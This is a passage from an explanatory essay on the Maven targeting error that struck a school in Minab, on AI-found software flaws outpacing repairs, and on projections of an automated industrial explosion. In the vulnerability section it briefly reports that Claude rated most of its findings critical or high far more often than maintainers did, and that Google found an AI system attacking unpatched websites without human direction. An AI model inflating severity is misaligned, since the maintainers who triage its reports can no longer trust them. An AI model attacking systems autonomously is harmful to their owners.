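That is as many reviewers on duty at once as the Scarlet Dragon cell had people in total. Maven reduced the staff needed to find and propose targets about a hundredfold, but a person still takes as long as before to check a target independently. But an army that saves nearly 2,000 posts can easily use 63 of them for reviewers, so a shortage of people does not explain why the Pentagon had almost nobody doing this work.

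Reviewers also don't have to work at the pace of the strikes, because buildings don't move and planners can check a target list before a war begins. The table assumes 1,000 targets and an eight-hour working day.

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers at work at any moment, to keep up with one day's strikes | Working days beforehand, for ten people | Working days beforehand, for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
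| 5 minutes | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 6 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 25 | 250 |

At half an hour per check, the ten people Central Command once had could have reviewed the first day's list in little more than a week, while the one person left would have needed about three months. These are rough figures, and properly mapping the civilians around a site could take much longer than half an hour. But the most important check for the school was looking at a recent image, which takes a few minutes.

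Checking targets in advance has limits. Missile launchers move, and commanders find new targets once the fighting starts, when they have the least time to examine them. Checks also go out of date. A reviewer in 2013 would have been right to call the Minab compound a military site, so a long list of possible targets needs regular review in peacetime, when the work doesn't feel urgent. There was ample time to recheck the Minab compound, since the school had been separate from the base for about a decade and the analyst's note was more than six years old.

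### Whether such systems make strikes more accurate

Maven's supporters think it improves decisions as well as speeding them up. CSIS writes that it can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is plausible, because staff who no longer spend nearly all their time collecting data can spend more of it on analysis, and a single map can show civilians and friendly forces beside the target. Some of Maven's AI tools also help estimate how many bystanders a strike would harm. Slower targeting methods have killed the wrong people too, as in the Kabul strike.

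An army could use the time AI saves to examine each target for longer or to attack more targets. According to the officials, the orders for Iran shortened the schedule for finalising targets, which left less time for scrutiny.

Accuracy also has to improve as strikes increase, just to keep the number of mistakes the same. If one target in 100 is wrong, 100 strikes produce one mistake and 1,000 strikes produce ten. A system that allows ten times as many strikes must cut the error rate to one in 1,000 to keep the total at one. This arithmetic leaves out any lives that a faster campaign might save by ending a war sooner, an effect that matters but is hard to measure.

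Nobody has published an error rate for Maven's targets or for the older methods. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, but they included the school in Minab. One known mistake among 13,000 targets would mean a very low error rate only if someone had examined the rest.

Palantir changed Maven after the strike. New functions recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. The change is sensible because software can compare the date of a record with recent images for thousands of targets. It also somewhat weakens the argument from the arithmetic above, since a machine could check every target first and send the doubtful ones to people.

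The repair would have saved the school only if Maven could read the analyst's note or a recent image of the site. It may also strengthen the habit that officials blamed. Staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch stale records now have better grounds for expecting it, and may look less carefully at whatever it fails to flag. The Pentagon could find out how far to trust the new functions by planting known bad records in a practice list and counting how many are caught by the software, by people working without it, and by people using it. If it has done so, it has not published the results.

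### Nine months without a published explanation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. By early March a preliminary review had found that US forces were probably responsible. At the average rate of the war's first 38 days, American forces struck another 2,400 targets in every week that passed before anyone corrected the process behind the mistake. The date of Palantir's repair is not public.

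The full investigation also began in March. In September, officials said it had been all but complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, The Atlantic noted that the Pentagon had still not named the causes, according to a Russian summary in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

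Congress has tried several ways to get the report. In June senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill seeks its release, and the House's draft would give the Pentagon 30 days to hand it over once it is complete, though the Pentagon can delay this by continuing to call the investigation unfinished. In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, brought articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cited the school and the dismantling of civilian-harm safeguards, according to the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times (*Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*). IBTimes UK reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January and have signalled that they will investigate the conduct of the war (*Pete Hegseth Faces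 Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*).

The strikes have continued. On 1 September, American bombs killed five civilians in and around a wedding in Kuhestak, a town 31 miles south of Minab. The United States said it had been aiming at a communications tower there. Vice President JD Vance promised the government would look into the bombing, but Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign of an inquiry.

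Less than five months after the Flash Crash, two American regulators published a detailed account of it, which exchanges and brokers could argue over and use to change their systems. NATO allies now use Maven too, but unless Washington has briefed them privately, they can learn how a school came to be on the target list only from leaks.

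## Software flaws found faster than they are repaired

The Pentagon had years to correct the one error in its records that put a school on a target list. Software maintainers have a different problem, because researchers using AI now find flaws much faster than anyone fixes them.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take over a machine. A repair passes through several groups of people before it protects anyone.

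| Step | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Security researchers and software companies, increasingly with AI | Searching the code for flaws |
| Checking | The finder, or a security firm the finder hires | Reproducing the flaw and judging how serious it is |
| Private report | The finder | Telling the maintainers, who look after the code, and nobody else |
| Repair | The maintainers | Changing the code and testing the change |
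| Release | The maintainers | Publishing the new version, often with a public notice |
| Installation | Everyone who runs the program | Testing the update on their own systems, then installing it |

Finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days or until a fix is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Many flaws also get a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone can refer to each flaw by the same name.

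A fix does not protect a machine that hasn't installed it. Releasing the fix may even put that machine in more danger, since anyone who reads it learns that older versions have a flaw.

### How the queue grows

Suppose a team receives r reports a day and repairs f of them. If it starts with no backlog, then after t days

backlog = (r − f) × t

and a new report waits about backlog / f days for its turn.

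Suppose a software team can repair ten flaws a day and used to receive ten reports a day. If AI triples the reports to 30 a day, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a month it stands at 600, and a new report has to wait 60 days. On day 45 the wait reaches 90 days, the usual period for keeping a flaw private, so flaws reported after that may become public before the team has repaired them. Doubling the team's speed would only slow the backlog's growth to ten a day.

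This kind of backlog grows by the same amount each day, so it is less explosive than a problem that keeps doubling. But the equation for delayed control assumed a fixed response delay, and here the delay gets longer every day as the queue grows.

Sorting the reports can help more than working faster. If three of the 30 daily reports describe dangerous flaws and the team can tell which, it can repair those immediately and still have time for seven others. The backlog grows as fast as before but contains only minor flaws.

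### Anthropic's ledger

The most detailed public record of such a queue comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and other partners access to Mythos, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and publishes a running count of what it finds.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had repaired 629. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three repairs a day. The number of unrepaired flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At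 their current pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to repair those flaws.

Four years is probably too pessimistic. Some of the reports are duplicates or false alarms that need no repair, and many were recent. The total also combines hundreds of separate queues, some of which may be short.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counts fewer fixes than Anthropic does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares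 the two counts and finds that Anthropic's 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. That makes 629 the better measure of repairs, but by either count most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

Garrity also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in those eight weeks. He had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic found twice. But if other researchers are finding the rest independently, attackers can too, so keeping flaws private until they are repaired gives less protection than it seems to.

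### Who checks the reports

Reviewers, like maintainers, have a backlog. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has not yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed.

In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanner that sends reports to maintainers without human review. Maintainers have to ask for it, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) says it is meant for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. Maintainers get the reports sooner, but they have to do the checking that Anthropic used to pay security firms to do.

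The added work depends on the quality of the reports, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner and judged only one invalid, though 11 duplicated other findings or known issues. Much of the internet relies on encryption software from the OpenSSL Corporation. Anton Arapov, who works there, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but rated Anthropic's as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He said a report with a working demonstration of the flaw lets an engineer verify it right away.

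Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. By early November he had assessed or begun to assess 34 Anthropic reports, of which 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were undecided. In January he had stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, giving up secrecy for these flaws to save time for more serious ones.

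Exaggerated severity ratings are particularly harmful because a team that cannot trust them has to read every finding before it knows what to repair first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

### More than 100,000 flaws

VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries in 2026 by 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 a day later, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the 2026 entries to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's Glasswing accounts for only about 0.5 per cent of them, so the total would have been almost the same if Anthropic had moved more slowly. Part of the rise comes from some organisations adding old flaws that nobody had catalogued.

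Specialists underestimated the surge. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, predicted that the year's total would most likely be about 59,000 entries, although it considered 100,000 possible, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). It raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Five months later the count had exceeded the June forecast by half, so a maintainer who had hired staff based on either forecast would have hired too few.

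Microsoft's figures are more encouraging because they count finished repairs. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes October's monthly update as a record, after nearly 1,000 fixes in September. In April, Microsoft had fixed 163 flaws, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). A rich company that owns its code can evidently speed up its repairs many times over when it finds flaws that much faster, though its customers still have to install the updates.

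### What attackers have done with them

Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 per cent and says it has stayed stable as the total has grown. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit a much smaller share, one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. Microsoft had fixed at least 4,000 flaws by October, but the US government had by then added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of flaws under attack.

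FIRST considers only a small share of the many disclosed flaws dangerous. In June it expected maintainers' work to roughly double in 2026, but it expected the workload of teams that install updates to stay steady if they concentrated on the dangerous flaws.

However, if the share of flaws that are exploited stays stable while the total grows, the number exploited still rises. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list, added nearly 500 in the first half of the year and had added 1,363 by mid-November, most of them after June. Some of those may be older flaws, but the increase is a reason not to rely too heavily on the reassuring figures from the spring.

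Attackers have also become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that the interval has shortened further since the summer. These medians cover only flaws that attackers did exploit. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication, when users had no warning, fell from 29 to 23 per cent.

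Google's researchers think most of the growth comes from flaws with published fixes, which attackers may be using AI to study. In November, Google reported finding an AI system that attacked websites with uninstalled updates without human direction, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Users who are slowest to update are most at risk, and faster repairs don't help them unless they install them.

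Garrity nonetheless concluded in July that AI had so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same proportion as for other flaws. He has since noted that attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic found, and treated this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a programme that finds flaws so that maintainers can repair them before attackers exploit them should produce a low number, so the figure could mean either that the repairs came in time or that nobody wanted to exploit the flaws.

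Defenders keep this advantage only if they use the time it gives them. Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Attackers exploited one of the flaws probably discovered by AI within four days of its disclosure.

### From three weeks to three days

Governments have responded mainly by shortening deadlines for the last step, installing the fix. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets these deadlines for civilian federal agencies. Its earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). Its 2021 rule carried no penalty for missing them.

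On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that revised its rules of 2019 and 2021. For each flaw, agencies must now assess whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. If a flaw falls in the worst category on all four criteria, the agency has three days to install the fix and must check whether someone has already broken in. CISA tested the criteria on one large agency's flaws and found that 1 per cent needed a three-day repair, while about 60 per cent could wait for the next routine upgrade.

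This is the sorting remedy from the queue example, and it addresses a weakness. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those under attack in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. By contrast, Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that average repair time among customers of the security firm Synack fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Organisations that pay a firm to keep testing their systems are probably more careful than most, so their improvement may not be typical.

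Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), written by lawyers and published by Mondaq, calls the timetable "bordering on unrealistic" and points out that it assumes a fix exists. If the software's maintainer has not yet written a fix, a deadline for users does not make one arrive sooner.

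The new deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued them. While agencies were still preparing, Microsoft's monthly fixes rose from 208 in June to more than 1,400 in October. CISA sometimes acted before the new deadlines took effect. When attackers were found to be using one of the Windows flaws fixed on 13 October, CISA gave agencies until 16 October to deal with it.

### Repairs written by AI

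AI can also speed up repairs. Microsoft uses it to both find and fix flaws, and Anthropic's scanner proposes fixes for some of the flaws it reports. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* describes another Anthropic product, Claude Security, which searches a company's code and drafts repairs. Its users repaired 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks.

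Between May and November, open-source maintainers repaired about three Anthropic-reported flaws a day. Ownership probably explains much of the gap between this rate and that of a company repairing its own code, though the comparison is rough because the flaws may differ in difficulty. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign an engineer to it the same day. An open-source maintainer has to understand a stranger's report and make sure the repair works for everyone who uses the code, often in unpaid spare time.

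Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repaired 271 flaws for a single release after searching its code with Mythos. Smaller projects can also keep up if the reports are few and well checked. KIberblick, which runs its own AI-assisted search, says maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. It checks each finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce, which limits how many flaws it can report.

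If old code contains a limited number of serious flaws, a burst of discovery could eventually leave fewer to find, and the backlog of repairs would shrink without anyone working faster. Nobody knows how close any large program is to that point. Meanwhile, AI assistants are writing new programs with new flaws, which often are never listed in a public catalogue.

### What sets the pace when code is cheap

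Serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks to repair on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Even if AI could write repairs instantly, someone would still have to decide whether to trust them, because accepting a faulty change can break thousands of other programs that depend on the code.

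Users have the same worry about updates. Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix in September for problems that its monthly update had caused, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*. Company security teams therefore often test updates before installing them across a network. Knight Capital's 2012 losses are an extreme example of what a careless installation can cost.

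Cloud companies avoid much of this delay because they run the software they maintain. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that these companies routinely repair AI-found flaws on their own systems without requesting a CVE number. Public counts therefore leave out some of the fastest repairs.

A hospital or factory may have to stop a scanner or a production line to install an update, then wait for the manufacturer to confirm that the equipment still works safely. AI can draft a repair overnight, but installing it may have to wait months for the next planned shutdown. Synack's manufacturing customers had an average of 2,486 computer systems and other digital assets each in 2025, up from 2,053 a year earlier.

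Organisations that cannot update quickly can still limit the damage by keeping vulnerable machines off the public internet and requiring a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes two security leaders, Rich Baich of AT&T and Hugh Thompson of the RSAC conference, who want their profession to put more effort into such prevention. These measures work even against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they do not depend on repairing flaws before attackers exploit them.

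Supermarkets use a controller called the XWEB EVO to run their refrigeration, and its maker stopped issuing fixes in March 2026. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in it and recorded the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American national vulnerability database. Shops that still use the controller can disconnect it from the internet, but they will have to replace it to get rid of the flaws.

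## Factories that could build more factories

Most physical production depends on people. Replacing a supermarket's refrigeration controller, for example, requires people to make, ship and fit the new one. A company can buy more machines, but it also needs workers to run them, and workers can't be manufactured. Robots that could do any physical job would remove this limit, because factories could then produce their own workforce. An industrial explosion is the projected runaway growth in physical production that would result as automated factories built more automated factories.

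Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out how this might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough. They expect AI to take over thinking work before physical work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a good model at once after training it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

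### From directed workers to self-copying machines

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could advise each one and reorganise the work of a whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, which they get by multiplying three gains. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker, the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm, and the manual workforce might double once AI had taken over office jobs.

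That gain would come only once, since people can work only so efficiently. The estimate also looks too high, because most of the world's workers already do physical work, leaving too few office staff to double the physical workforce.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of mines, power stations and factories would copy itself as a whole, with each part making things that the others need, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that such a network could at first double in about a year.

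One way to estimate how quickly factories could build more factories is to compare what they produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced about $1 of value in 2022 for every $2 of buildings and equipment they owned. If all of that value had been new buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to match what they already had. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten that time by a factor of two to four.

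The other approach is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the best people do, might be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building more and more robots also requires new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. If AI did the engineering and management for free, the estimate would fall to about one year. These figures are rough, and one of the note's appendices gives "a few years" instead.

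The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce faster because they have more surface area, relative to their volume, through which to take in material. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, so Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast such machines could reproduce. Because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, they conclude that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is loose, since fruit flies feed on material that plants have already made, while most machines would have to start from rock.

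### How falling costs speed up the loop

If technology stood still, the doubling time would stay the same. But manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives the example of solar power, whose cost fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of production. At that rate, three doublings nearly halve the cost.

Cheaper robots would speed up the loop. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, so the population grows twice as fast. Estimates for other industries range from about one to ten doublings of production for each halving of cost, and the figure for the whole economy is about three. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

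Suppose output doubles every year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The last column of the table applies the limit of 1.44 doubling times, from the theory of delayed control, to a harm that grows at the same rate as output.

| Doublings so far | Time each of the last three took | Years elapsed | Output compared with the start | Longest response delay that could still work |
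|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 3 | 8 times | 17 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times | 9 months |
| 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times | 4 months |
| 12 | 6½ weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 times | 9 weeks |
| 15 | 3 weeks | 5.8 | 32,768 times | 5 weeks |

Each set of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3 / (1 − ½) = 6 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so output would be infinite by the end of that time. If the doubling time halved after every doubling instead of every three, output would become infinite in two years, and if it halved after every five, in ten. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the same result from different assumptions. In its model, the economy accumulates both data and machines, and output grows without bound in a finite time.

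No real economy can do this, so the model must fail before the six years are up. Energy gives a rough idea of when. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and about 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, it would exceed all of that after 13 or 14 doublings, more than three months before the end. The learning curve would probably fail too. When Davidson and Hadshar extend their fastest curve to the largest number of robots they think the Earth could power, the doubling time falls below a second.

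The model reaches infinity because its doubling time shrinks to zero. A minimum doubling time would prevent this, but the growth would still be very hard to govern if that minimum were as short as a month. In the example, an institution that takes a year to respond has lost control by the fourth year, long before the model breaks down.

### An estimate from government tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar starting speed from better data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He then takes input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and uses von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow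 if it reinvested everything it made.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and because there would be no workers for extra factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, one of a series of posts behind the article, he estimates that methods better suited to robots would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

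These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because there are few capable robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

The calculation assumes full automation and does not estimate how likely it is. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

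### Power, minerals and building sites

A solar panel has to produce as much energy as went into making it before it can contribute to growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that an electricity industry built from today's solar panels would take about 1.6 years to make up for everything used to build it. Such an economy could not double in much less than 13 months, however cheap everything else became. Including the other industries raises the doubling time to about 17 months.

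Binder responds by proposing solar panels that last only one year. Manufacturers make today's panels to last 25 years, and much of the material is there for durability. One-year panels could generate the energy needed to make them in about ten days, even including the energy for batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After accounting for factories and transport delays, he finds that the power system could double in ten days to a month. The design exists only on paper and depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so it is much weaker evidence than the earlier one-year figure, which is based on existing industries.

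Minerals look like a smaller obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much equipment for the same output over the first several doublings, which would reduce growth only slightly. Oil is scarcer, and building enough factories and machines to quadruple the economy would use up most of what remains. An economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power would double in closer to two years than one.

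New mines can take more than a decade to open, with much of that time spent on exploration and permits. A long wait does not by itself prevent fast growth, because people can open many mines at once. But if output doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, its builders need to plan for an economy eight times as large. Forecasting is then essential, and mining companies have often misjudged demand in economies that grew far more slowly.

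Factories take less time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026) find in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Chinese firms can build one in six to nine months when money is not a constraint, while most Western projects take two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Even with such delays, Binder's automated economy doubles in under two years.

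Permits are a political limit, and Binder thinks they would slow the build-out without stopping it. He argues that a state that refused the robots would see its neighbours grow rich, and that if every large country refused, a smaller one would be tempted: "Someone would say yes." Von Neumann argued similarly against bans, and the argument is strong here because rivals would gain from cheating. But a small country that accepted the robots would still need chips and machine tools from the countries that had refused them.

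### Chips, gears and customers

The supply of chips could limit growth more than anything else. Readers of Part 1 objected that the most advanced chip factories are so complex, and take so long to equip, that their output might not double every year no matter how much is spent. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admitted that his tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. A shortage of one part can stop production even if that part is a tiny share of costs.

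Denain and Rivière found that the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small fast motor move a heavy limb, limits how many humanoid robots can be built. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 robots a year, some 30 times the number they built in 2025 but few compared with the world's billions of manual workers. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though, and Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise their output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

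Demand seems unlikely to stop an industrial explosion early on, though who would buy all the later output is unclear. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and tenfold growth takes only three or four doublings. People would surely think of new things to want after that, but a government racing to arm itself, or a few owners with vast projects, could easily become the main customer. Demand could therefore determine what the later factories make.

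### What robots still cannot do

All these estimates assume robots that can do what human hands do, which don't yet exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, but 89.4 per cent of the time in a standard simulated test of handling objects. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but real homes are evidently much harder for robots than simulations.

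People disagree about whether the obstacle is the robot's hardware or the software that controls it. Binder blames the software. Remote-controlled arms have been used to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so a machine with a competent operator can already do skilled work. *Physical AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives more weight to the hardware. Motors, batteries and sensors improve much more slowly than software, and each company designs its robots differently, which keeps parts expensive.

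If control is the main problem, progress could be quick. According to Epoch AI, the largest models for robotic handling train with only about 1 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI models, so developers have plenty of room to use more. Anthropic tested its general-purpose models on several robot bodies. The models could not control a humanoid without a ready-made program for its movements, but Mythos Preview scored 0.389 on the company's combined scale, against 0.115 for the older Opus 4. In July, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 466* that an Anthropic model had completed robot tasks on its own 20 times as fast as an earlier human record. A fast result on selected tasks doesn't show that a robot could do a whole job.

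Factories also need robots that rarely stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that a factory running at 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many customers want 99.99 per cent, which allows about three minutes of downtime a month. The robot maker Agility says it has reached this level in specific uses, but not for general-purpose work.

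### Robots and drones in production now

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9 per cent more than a year earlier, a pace at which the stock doubles in about eight years. Companies installed more than 600,000 robots, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new ones replaced old ones. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

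Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025, and how quickly production has been doubling.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3½ years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2¾ years |

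The high growth figure for humanoids is measured from a base of a few hundred, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which do far more useful work, have the slowest growth.

A few plants already run with little human labor. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots near Mount Fuji for more than two decades, and can leave parts of the process unattended for weeks. Its robots have not multiplied out of control, because other companies, with human workers, supply the materials, parts and power. Newer plants also need staff. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its Oregon factory to make up to 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of the largest car plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

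The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly people can increase production without robots. Ukrainian makers of small attack drones, which pilots steer using the drone's camera, started in workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year. Russia built large factories for long-range drones based on an Iranian design, and in September 2025 it launched about 800 drones and decoys in one night, according to the Ukrainian air force. Production also rose quickly in the Second World War. At its fastest, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling in less than six months.

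Human institutions have already lived through arms production that doubled within one budget year, but only for particular weapons. Wartime governments took workers and materials from other industries to do it, and production fell sharply when the war ended. A self-expanding industry would not have to take workers from other industries, and its owners might have no reason to stop expanding it.

### Data centres and the wait for electricity

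Building data centres for AI is the closest current example of an industrial rush, and electricity has become the main constraint. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours the year before, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It expected their use to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Companies can put up a data centre in a year or two, but the agency found that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

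The strain has already reached customers of PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, serving 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power stations, and in July 2024 the price rose more than ninefold, from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. The grid's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres, including some that had not yet been built.

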